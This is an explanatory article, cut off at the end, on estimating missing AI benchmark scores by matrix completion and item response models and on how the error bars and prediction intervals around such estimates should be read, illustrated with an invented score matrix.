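# Showing Estimated AI Benchmark Scores with Error Bars: How Readers Interpret Them

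## What an estimated benchmark score is and why reports use one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. GPQA Diamond, for example, has hard multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs in real software for the model to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, often in a system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks), and other organisations collect them in leaderboards, indices and policy reports. The term "capability report" covers all of these publications.

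Capability reports are mainly used to compare models, but the models have rarely all been run on the same benchmarks. One way to fill the gaps is with estimated scores. An estimated score is calculated from other results, for a benchmark that nobody ran the model on. Statisticians call it an imputed score.

### A score matrix with gaps

The models, benchmarks and scores in the table below are invented. Quiz consists of multiple-choice science questions, Maths of competition problems, Repair of software faults, and Browse of tasks on live websites. Scores are percentages.

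| Model (release year) | Quiz | Maths | Repair | Browse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (2024) | 88 | 41 | 22 | – |
| Birch (2025) | 94 | 63 | 38 | 30 |
| Cedar (2026) | – | 82 | 61 | – |
| Dogwood (2026) | – | 85 | – | 52 |

This table, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, is a score matrix. It has scores in eleven of its sixteen cells, but real ones are much emptier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few results, 23.3% of the cells were filled, for 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible total.

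Suppose that Cedar has no Browse score because the run cost too much. Benchmarks like Browse make a model act over many steps, and the testers pay for each one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web because the run was expected to cost about $20,000. That case is extreme. The cheapest benchmark on the same leaderboard averages $13 per evaluation, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. For the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one software benchmark costs more than $2,200. The total also grows with the number of models. Running the leaderboard's nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). These costs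 are hardest on small academic groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links this burden to the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to run many models.

Alder's score under Browse is blank because its provider withdrew the model before Browse existed. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) tried to collect about 1.1 million results on individual test questions from 18 leading models but could not get 4.29% of them, partly because some model versions had become unavailable. It used predictions in place of the missing results. Companies deploy some other models only internally, so Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, has no results of its own for them. Some outside testers who do get access before release told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now have far less time with each model.

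The two blanks under Quiz are there because testers stopped using it. Birch had already scored 94, and every new model would score near the top. Benchmark users call this saturation, and Ho and colleagues find that most benchmarks reach it within years or even months. Indices change which tests they include as a result. The fourth version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index moved from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1. After each change, older models have no scores on the new tests unless someone goes back and tests them.

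The remaining blank is Dogwood's score under Repair. In this example, the developer ran the test but did not publish the result. Readers can't tell this blank from one left because nobody ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Those pairs would have had no published score if that party had withheld its results. The count does not show how often developers withhold scores because they are disappointing.

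### Measured, estimated and composite scores

A measured score comes from running the model on the benchmark, but it can vary with chance and with how the test is run. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released with a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that chance alone can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that changing the software that administers the test can move it by more than 5.

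An estimated score is calculated from existing scores, without running the missing test. For example, Birch and Dogwood both scored 33 points lower on Browse than on Maths. Cedar scored 82 on Maths, so a crude estimate of its Browse score is 49. Two models are too few for a reliable estimate. Real methods such as BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, use the whole matrix of scores, but their results are still calculations. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), a recent attempt at the same task, warns that this is "not a new evaluation of generated answers".

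A composite index gives each model one number for its overall ability. Some composites average scores over a fixed list of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead places models on a common scale by fitting a capability value to whatever scores exist. It draws on 41 benchmarks and links them through models that have scores on several, as Birch links all four columns of the invented table. The fit can describe Cedar's general capability, but it doesn't fill Cedar's empty Browse cell. An estimated score for that cell is an estimate of what Cedar would get on Browse.

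However, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. Anyone who uses one of these curves to fill in a model's missing score has produced an estimated score.

### The error bar as a mark

On a chart, Cedar's 49 might appear as a dot with a vertical line through it from 41 to 57. That line is an error bar. It shows a range, but readers can't tell from the line alone what kind of range it is. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, Stoczynski, Zis and colleagues (2026) list standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval and plain range among the possibilities, and say that published error bars often have no label.

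The kinds of error bar differ enough to matter. A standard deviation describes how widely individual results spread. A standard error describes how far their average would typically move if someone repeated the whole measurement. A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. A credible interval contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability, given a statistical model and the data. The natural choice for an estimated score is a prediction interval, a range that should contain a single new result. Here, that result is the score Cedar would get if someone paid for the Browse run.

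Error bars have three different meanings in work from Epoch AI alone. On its benchmark charts, they show one standard error either side of the mean. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI specifies a 90% credible interval, which is about 1.6 times as long as a one-standard-error bar if the uncertainty has the usual bell shape. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, which introduced the approach behind the index, the bar shows how far a model's capability value can shift before the misfit to the data grows by 5%, a range that has no probability attached to it.

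### Three kinds of missing score

How much readers can trust an estimate depends on why the score is missing. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, with easily confused names.

Scores are missing completely at random when every cell has the same chance of being empty. *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale with a flat battery. In the invented table, the equivalent would be a disk failure that wiped five cells regardless of what they held, leaving a fair sample of the whole. Researchers can also create this condition on purpose. *CollabEval* (2026) comes close within a single benchmark by running each new model on a small, independently selected set of questions and imputing its scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that popular models and popular benchmarks were over-represented in their matrix, so the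 condition looks unrealistic across benchmarks.

Scores are missing at random when the chance that a score is missing depends only on data the analyst has. The missing scores may still differ systematically from the recorded ones, as long as the analyst's data account for the difference. In *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) give the example of blood pressure, which doctors measure less often in young, healthy patients, who also tend to have lower readings. Among patients of the same age and heart health, however, the recorded and unrecorded readings may well be similar. The Quiz column fits this description, since testers dropped the test for all 2026 models and the table includes the release year. Even so, no 2026 model has a Quiz score, so any estimate has to extrapolate from older models. The ECI is a milder,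 real example. Its makers prioritize leading models and admit in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". If known facts such as a model's size explain those gaps, the scores are also roughly missing at random.

Scores are "missing not at random" when the chance that a score is missing depends on something unobserved, such as the score itself. Suppose Dogwood scored 48 on Repair, and its developer left the score out because Cedar had 61. The other three models scored on average about 22 points lower on Repair than on Maths, so the crude method gives Dogwood 63. That is 15 points too high, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the table. Bhaskaran and Smeeth describe a medical parallel, in which a doctor is more likely to record the body mass index of a patient who looks overweight. They also say that no test on the dataset can establish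 that values are missing at random, because that depends on the missing values themselves, so the analyst has to argue it from background knowledge.

### The case for plotting estimates with error bars

The argument for filling gaps on a chart with estimated scores and drawing an error bar around each one depends on all four of its premises.

1. An estimate misleads less than a gap. Readers will compare the models anyway, and the usual ways of coping with blanks are poor. Keep only the benchmarks with a score for every invented model, and Maths alone survives. Keep only the models with a full row, and Birch alone survives. Average whatever scores each model has, and Cedar (71.5) comes out ahead of Dogwood (68.5), although Dogwood did better on the one test they share; Dogwood's average includes the hard Browse test and Cedar's does not. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More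 Robust NLP System Evaluation*, object to discarding data or ignoring tasks for this reason: it can bias the evaluation. An estimate of 49 would at least let the reader see that Cedar and Dogwood are probably close on Browse.

2. The uncertainty of the estimate can be calculated. Filling a cell and then treating the number as measured is a known mistake. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, warn that putting an average in place of each missing value can bias results and make confidence intervals artificially narrow, and *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* contains a similar caution about standard errors. Better methods carry the doubt along. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and the spread among the versions adds to the final uncertainty. Another approach is to hide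 scores that do exist, predict them and record the misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this, and use the misses to put a 90% prediction interval around each estimate.

3. Readers can read the interval. With Cedar at 49, a bar from 41 to 57 and Dogwood's measured 52, a reader should conclude that either model might be ahead on Browse. The bar conveys this in very little space, and it is a familiar device. When Stoczynski and colleagues put six graphs to 3,506 students on biology courses in the United States, roughly 70% rated the bar graph with error bars easy to interpret. Those ratings concern ease, of course, and a graph can be easy to misread.

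4. Findings from other kinds of chart apply to this one. Much of the evidence about error bars comes from other subjects, like the biological measurements in the students' graphs, where a bar sums up many observations of the thing plotted. The bar around Cedar's 49 sums up no observations of Cedar on Browse. Still, the mark on the page is the same, and so is the reader's task, which is to compare two values and judge whether the difference between them is larger than the doubt about them. If people bring the same habits to both charts, whatever helps or misleads them on one should do so on the other.

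## How missing scores are calculated from other results

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and every method for estimating a missing score relies on this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark in their score matrix with the one it correlated with most strongly. For 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could compare, that correlation was at least 0.85 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some of these correlations are based on only a few models. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web searching, correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both, all of them frontier models that differ mainly in overall strength.

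### Matrix completion with BenchPress

Matrix completion fills the gaps in a table by fitting a simple pattern to the known entries. Recommender systems use it to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings. BenchPress treats models as the viewers and benchmarks as the films. Cedar's missing Browse score in the invented matrix can illustrate its five steps, although four models are far too few for a serious estimate.

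1. BenchPress moves each percentage score s to the logit scale, log(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. Percentages are cramped near the ends of their range. A model that goes from 94% to 99% has got rid of five-sixths of its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has got rid of a tenth. On the logit scale, the step from 94 to 99 is about nine times as long as the step from 50 to 55. In the Browse column, Birch's 30 becomes −0.85 and Dogwood's 52 becomes 0.08. Results that aren't percentages, such as ratings on the programming site Codeforces, skip this step.

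2. It standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Hard and easy benchmarks are now on the same footing. Cedar's 82 on Maths becomes 0.79, meaning 0.79 standard deviations above the column's average, and its 61 on Repair becomes 1.26.

3. It adds together an overall level, an offset for the model and an offset for the benchmark. Cedar's offset is the average of its two standardised scores, 1.03. Since every column now averages zero, the overall level and the benchmark offsets are zero as well, and the model's offset supplies the whole estimate at this stage. Browse's own level comes back in step 5.

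4. It adds a correction for what the offsets miss, since they treat Cedar as equally strong at everything. Each model gets two numbers, or factors, and so does each benchmark. BenchPress multiplies Cedar's first number by Browse's first number, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the two products. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. An algorithm finds them by holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then swapping, and repeating. A penalty on large values limits how closely the fit can follow noise, and BenchPress averages ten runs from different random starting points. Suppose the correction for Cedar on Browse is −0.20. The estimate falls from 1.03 to 0.83.

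5. It reverses the first two steps. Multiplying 0.83 by the Browse column's standard deviation (0.46) and adding its mean (−0.38) gives 0 on the logit scale, which is a score of 50%. Without the correction in step 4, the estimate would have been 52%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors and chose two because that number gave the best predictions of hidden scores. They tested this with a simpler completion method that has no separate offsets, then used two factors in their main method. Two factors also gave the best predictions on the logit scale when they removed the 17 newest models from the data and predicted each one's scores from older models and some of its own scores. Their other evidence is weaker because it comes from small parts of the matrix with no gaps. Two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models in those parts, but the one with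 the most benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks and only six models.

The factors in the completed matrix give some idea of what drives the estimates. The main one is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models furthest towards the coding end are versions of Claude.

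### How close the BenchPress estimates come

The main tests use the trimmed matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which held 2,604 scores in May 2026. A model needed at least 15 scores to stay in the matrix, and a benchmark needed at least eight. Other cut-offs gave similar accuracy. The scores mix developers' own results with outside tests, run with different settings. An estimate from this matrix is therefore a guess at the score that would be publicly reported for a model, which may differ from the result of a carefully controlled run.

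To measure BenchPress's accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the remaining scores, and repeated this with different random splits. The median error was 4.63 percentage points, roughly half the error of about 10 points from predicting each benchmark's average score for every model. A few regression methods did about as well as BenchPress, but they left at least 14% of the hidden scores without a prediction. On a larger matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points.

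Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores, along with results from five similar models, and asked it for the hidden score. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them. The advantage may come partly from leaderboard results that GPT-5.5 had memorised, which would not help with a test nobody has run.

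These tests hide some scores of models whose other scores BenchPress already has. Predicting scores for a newly released model is harder, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they used only the scores of earlier models and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model to predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

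The 2.6 figure is too low because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the matrix. Once ten are revealed, ten of its 21 "errors" are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. This affects models with many scores much less, and their errors fall more slowly.

| Model | Scores in the matrix | Median error, 1 known | 5 known | 10 known |
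|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For a score that really is missing, an error of 4 to 6 points seems more realistic, even with ten known results.

The error also depends on which scores are known. In a search for the five most useful benchmarks, the best set was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which lowered the median error to 3.93. With five cheaper benchmarks, it was 4.55. Both figures again count the known scores as perfect predictions, and the search used the same matrix as the test, so the error for a new model would probably be somewhat higher.

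Zeng and Papailiopoulos then tested 16 possible reasons why some scores are easier to predict than others, often by removing data and checking whether the error rose. A benchmark's scores are easier to predict when many models have scores on it, when another benchmark correlates strongly with it, and when the models' scores are close together. A model's scores are easier to predict when many of its other scores are known, when another model has a similar pattern of results, and when the matrix includes fairly recent models. Scores were also easier to predict for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and for high-scoring models. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference to the error, and there was no clear evidence that removing a developer's other models increased it.

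### The logistic model behind the ECI

The ECI comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's ability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Epoch AI fits all three quantities together from the known scores, using a Bayesian method that also yields credible intervals. The method doesn't use a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

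The slope affects the expected score even when two benchmarks have the same difficulty. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and in ARC-AGI they solve visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 and no score on either benchmark has an ability 4.6 points above that difficulty. For WeirdML, the formula turns 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368 into an expected score of 59%. For ARC-AGI, it turns 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966 into an expected score of 72%.

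Below the difficulty level, the order reverses. According to Epoch AI, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. An error in the ECI therefore changes the estimate more on benchmarks with steeper curves, such as ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, an ECI value that is one point too high adds about 2 percentage points to the WeirdML estimate and about 5 to the ARC-AGI estimate.

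Epoch AI points out that, at the ends of the curve, a wide range of ECI values correspond to a similar score. A very strong model's estimated score on an easy benchmark will be close to 100% even if its ECI is fairly inaccurate. A model's estimates can also change without new tests of that model, because Epoch AI refits the whole system as results for other models arrive. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value.

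BenchPress and the ECI are mathematically similar. On the logit scale, the ECI formula becomes α(C − D), which is linear in the model's ability C. Standardising a benchmark's column removes both the slope α and the difficulty D. If the ECI formula were exactly right and every model had a score on every benchmark, the model's offset in step 3 of BenchPress would give the correct answer, and the correction in step 4 would be zero.

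Real matrices violate both conditions. When only strong models have scores on a benchmark, its column average is high, and BenchPress's correction has to offset this. The ECI handles that problem more directly because it estimates difficulty and ability together. But it cannot represent a model that is unusually good at one kind of task, because any two models with the same ECI get the same expected score on every benchmark.

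Ho and colleagues represented each model's ability with a single number for simplicity, knowing that it could not capture everything a model can do. They compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones using R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures are weaker evidence than the BenchPress tests because the researchers had used the same scores to fit the formula.

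The formula's errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The correction in BenchPress can pick up differences like these. Its coding factor has the Claude models at one end, which suggests that the correction does so at least in part.

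### Gaussian imputation and MatrixFormer

Gaussian imputation estimates missing scores directly from the correlations between benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) treats a model's standardised scores as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The estimate for a missing score is its average value given the known ones. With a single known score, this is that score multiplied by the correlation between the two benchmarks. If Browse and Maths had a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on Maths would get an estimate 0.8 standard deviations above average on Browse. With several known scores, the formula also allows for their overlap, so that two nearly identical maths tests don't count twice.

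This method works very well when there is enough data to estimate the correlations. Smola used 5,452 models with complete results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, and predicted scores on the other subjects from five of them with an R² of about 0.92. On an earlier, sparse version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, R² was close to zero. For one choice of five benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. To estimate correlations from a table with gaps, the method also assumes that scores are missing at random, which Smola says is unlikely.

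*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills in missing entries in any table of numbers. Its developers trained it on more than a million artificial tables with hidden entries, and it needs no further training on benchmark scores. They compared it with Smola's Gaussian predictor by revealing up to 15 scores per model. On the sparse BenchPress data, MatrixFormer's error was 0.91 standard deviations, against 1.18 for the Gaussian predictor, which did about as badly as guessing the average. On the complete MMLU data, the Gaussian predictor was slightly better, at 0.27 against 0.29. Which one is more accurate seems to depend mostly on how many cells are empty.

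### Small median errors and large individual ones

A median error of 4.6 points means that half of the estimates miss by less than that and half by more, possibly by much more. Suppose ten estimates miss by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 17 and 31 points. Their median error is 4.5 points and their mean error is 8. If the worst miss were 60 points instead of 31, the median would still be 4.5.

BenchPress's errors are lopsided in this way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because "a few large misses would dominate the mean". The median is a sensible measure of typical accuracy, but it leaves out the misses that would do the most damage in a capability report.

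Measures that square each error give large misses more weight. R² is one of them, which partly explains why Smola's result on similar data looks so much worse than 4.6 points. Smola also revealed far fewer scores per model. In the MatrixFormer comparison, one model's known score was 15 standard deviations above the average on a benchmark that only two of the other models had taken. The Gaussian predictor used that score to predict the model's other results. This one round of testing raised the predictor's average error over ten rounds from 0.64 to 0.72 on a matrix pooled from nine leaderboards.

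The median also mixes easy cells with hard ones. An error of 0.5 on the logit scale turns a score of 50% into 62%, but 95% into only 97%. Nearly saturated benchmarks therefore contribute many small errors, which are a poor guide to the error on a score in the middle of the range. Typical percentage errors also vary about fortyfold across the 84 models in the matrix.

Part of this variation can be predicted before anyone runs the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave each estimate a risk score, based on how much different prediction methods disagree and how much related data the matrix holds. The fifth of estimates with the lowest risk scores had a median error of 1.8 points. If a chart shows 50 for Cedar on Browse and gives only the method's overall median error, readers can't tell whether that estimate is in the lowest-risk fifth or is one where BenchPress can be off by 20 points.

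## What the interval around an estimated score covers

Suppose a chart shows an estimated Browse score of 50 for Cedar, with an error bar from 40 to 60. The bar could represent any of four quantities.

| What the bar shows | Question it answers | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Error from a finite set of questions | How far might the score move with other questions of the same kind? | More questions |
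| Variation between runs | How far might the score move if the model answered the same questions again? | More runs |
| Uncertainty about the expected score | What should the model score on average, given its other results? | More results on other benchmarks |
| Range for the score if run | What score would someone get by running the test once? | A more accurate prediction method |

The prediction interval, which is the range for the score a model would get if the benchmark were run, is normally the widest of the four because it has to allow for everything that could make the actual result differ from the estimate.

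### Intervals for measured scores

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. The usual standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 6 points, to each side of the score. It runs from 64% to 76%.

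This formula treats the 200 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. Most benchmarks have no such pool, because someone wrote or picked the questions. But people who read a science score generally want to know how well the model answers science questions, not only those 200.

Running the test again removes only part of this error, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new questions. Suppose the model always gets 100 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 80 right half the time. Its average is still 70%. On these same questions, 95% of single runs would land within about 4.4 points of that average, and the mean of 16 runs would land within 1.1. For the wider pool of questions, the interval is 6.4 points either side after one run and 4.7 after 16.

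Epoch AI reported a score of 55% plus or minus 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, averaged over 16 runs. With 198 questions and 16 runs, random variation in the model's answers could account for a standard error of at most 0.9 points. If the 3 points are one standard error, as on Epoch AI's charts, most of it must come from the limited number of questions. A 95% interval would then run from about 49% to 61%, which still excludes the 65% the developer reported. The interval does not cover any difference in evaluation settings.

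Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for model evaluations, with a correction when questions come in related groups. The correction can be large. Artificial Analysis runs 40 hard physics problems from the benchmark CritPt v2 five times each. For a model that scores 50%, treating the 200 attempts as separate questions gives an interval of 6.9 points either side. If the model gets the same result on a problem every time, the interval widens to 15.5 points, because the attempts provide only 40 independent results. Different tasks can also be related. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by the same organisation, has 91 tasks, but they belong to four business scenarios and share files, so a model that misreads one scenario may fail many tasks at once.

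Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) that the standard formula gives unreliable intervals on small benchmarks. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many results follow a bell curve. If a model solves 2 of 40 problems, the formula gives 5% plus or minus 6.8 points, so the interval starts below zero. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, covers the true success rates that would make 2 out of 40 an unsurprising result, and runs from about 1% to 17%. A Bayesian credible interval is similar.

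Their objection matters more as testing moves from quiz questions to long tasks. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is already small for the standard formula, and two tests in the current Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, have only 66 and 70 tasks. A Wilson or Bayesian interval seems the better default for benchmarks of this size. Neither corrects for grouped questions, so Miller's adjustment is still necessary.

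### What repeated runs leave out of an index's interval

A composite index can look very precise if its interval comes only from repeated runs. Suppose someone reruns every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index many times, and 95% of the resulting index scores fall within one point of the average. This is plausible, because random variation across the nine tests partly cancels out. It would be useful to know, but it would not mean that the index measures general ability to within a point.

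The size of the gap can be estimated from the three small tests in version 5.0.1: Terminal-Bench-Science (70 tasks, 15% of the index), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks, 10%) and CritPt (40 problems, 10%). If a model solves half the tasks on each and its results never vary between runs, an interval from repeated runs would include no error from these tests. But their small numbers of tasks alone would give the whole index an interval of about 2.6 points either side. That is close to a worst case for these three tests, since scores further from 50% have smaller standard errors, but it leaves out error from the other six.

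Changes in grading are another source of error that repeated runs miss. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. More runs under the old set-up would have repeated the old graders' mistakes.

Artificial Analysis states such limits for its Code2Video-AA test. Each model writes code for 114 short videos, and an AI judge compares pairs of videos to produce Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into a scale. The published 95% intervals "reflect the sampling of comparisons, not variation across briefs or repeated runs". More comparisons would therefore narrow the intervals even if no model made another video.

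### BenchPress's 90% prediction interval

Zeng and Papailiopoulos build prediction intervals from BenchPress's errors on hidden scores. Their five-step method, conformal calibration, makes the intervals wide enough to have covered most past errors.

1. Hide some known scores, predict them, and record how far each prediction misses.

2. Give each hidden score its risk score, which is higher when the prediction looks less reliable. The small neural network that calculates it learns from the errors in other rounds of hiding, and the hidden score is not among its inputs.

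3. Divide each miss by its risk score. A 6-point miss with a risk score of 4 becomes 1.5, and a 6-point miss with a risk score of 2 becomes 3. The second miss was more surprising, so it counts for more.

4. Find the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. Say it is 2.5.

5. For a new estimate, multiply this value by the risk score and go that far to each side. If Cedar's estimate of 50 on Browse has a risk score of 5.4, the interval extends 2.5 × 5.4 = 13.5 points each way, from 36.5 to 63.5. An estimate with a risk score of 2 would get 5 points each way.

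The method requires the new cell to be comparable to the hidden ones, so that its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It doesn't depend on errors following a bell curve or on good risk scores. Poor risk scores would make the intervals wider than necessary for some cells and too narrow for others, but about 90% of the intervals would still contain the true score.

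Zeng and Papailiopoulos report widths of 19.56 points for the 80% interval, 27.01 for the 90% interval and 35.43 for the 95% interval. These are almost certainly full widths, from one end of the bar to the other. Half of BenchPress's errors are below 4.63 points, and if the errors followed a bell curve with that median, 80% of them would be within 8.8 points. That is close to 9.8, which is half of 19.56. If 19.56 were the distance from the estimate to one end of the bar, the errors would have to be spread out far more unevenly than a bell curve.

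So the typical bar reaches about 13.5 points to each side, compared with 6 for the model that scored 70% on 200 questions. Those two bars use different levels, but when both are set at 90%, the measured score's interval is 10.7 points wide and BenchPress's is about two and a half times as wide. A measured score of 70% would have a 90% interval as wide as BenchPress's if it came from 31 questions. The comparison gives only a rough sense of how precise an estimate is, because the measured interval describes performance on a wider pool of questions, while BenchPress's describes the score someone would report.

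The intervals narrow as more models take the benchmark. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, hid ten scores on each, and varied how many of the remaining scores they gave BenchPress. The median 80% interval was 32.3 points wide with five scores, 25.3 with ten, and 23.0 with 20. New benchmarks have few results, so their intervals are the widest.

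### Why average coverage can fail for one model

In the same experiment, the 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores. This is very close to the intended 80%, but it is an average over many models and benchmarks.

Intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time on average can do so much less often for a particular model. Suppose there are 100 estimates, 80 for ordinary models and 20 for one unusual model. The intervals contain the true score in 76 of the 80 ordinary cases (95%) and in 14 of the 20 unusual ones (70%). The overall rate is 90 out of 100, which matches the 90% label, but a reader interested in the unusual model sees that same label on intervals that contain its true score only 70% of the time.

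Risk scores are meant to prevent this by giving the unusual model wider bars. This works only if the warning signs are visible beforehand. If all the prediction methods make the same mistake about a model, their agreement will make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

Coverage is also hard to check for a single model. If 20 scores are hidden and the true coverage is 90%, the expected number of scores inside their intervals is 18, but 16 would not be surprising, and 16 is also the expected number if the true coverage is 80%.

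Coverage may be least certain for the models that matter most in capability reports. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. The methods did markedly worse on models stronger than those they had learned from. BenchPress, which has a different task, did better on high-scoring models than on weak ones. But its published interval widths come from hiding scores at random in a matrix that already contains other models of the same generation. A new model that is better than all of them breaks the exchangeability condition. Scores that developers chose not to publish also break it, because the calibration can use only published scores.

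Intervals in a report on a new frontier model would be more convincing if they were calibrated on past releases, using only the data available before each release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their point estimates that way, and the intervals need the same test.

### From an ECI interval to a range of scores

The ECI's 90% credible interval is about a model's general ability, so it needs converting before it can go on a benchmark chart. Suppose a model has an ECI of 150 with an interval from 147 to 153, and has no score on ARC-AGI. That benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on Epoch AI's scale. At the lower end of the interval, the expected score is

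1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × (147 − 145.4))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.336)) = 58%.

At the upper end, 0.21 × 7.6 = 1.596, which gives 83%. The expected score at 150 is 72%, so the bar extends 14 percentage points down and 11 up. It is uneven because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

This calculation treats the difficulty and slope as known exactly, but both are estimated in the same fit as the model's ability, and the three are strongly correlated. The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values, called posterior draws. A more accurate method is to calculate the expected score for each draw and take the middle 90% of the results.

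Even then, the bar would show only uncertainty about the expected score. Actual scores scatter around the curve because models have particular strengths, testers use different settings, and runs vary. Epoch AI includes this scatter in its statistical model, with a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ)),

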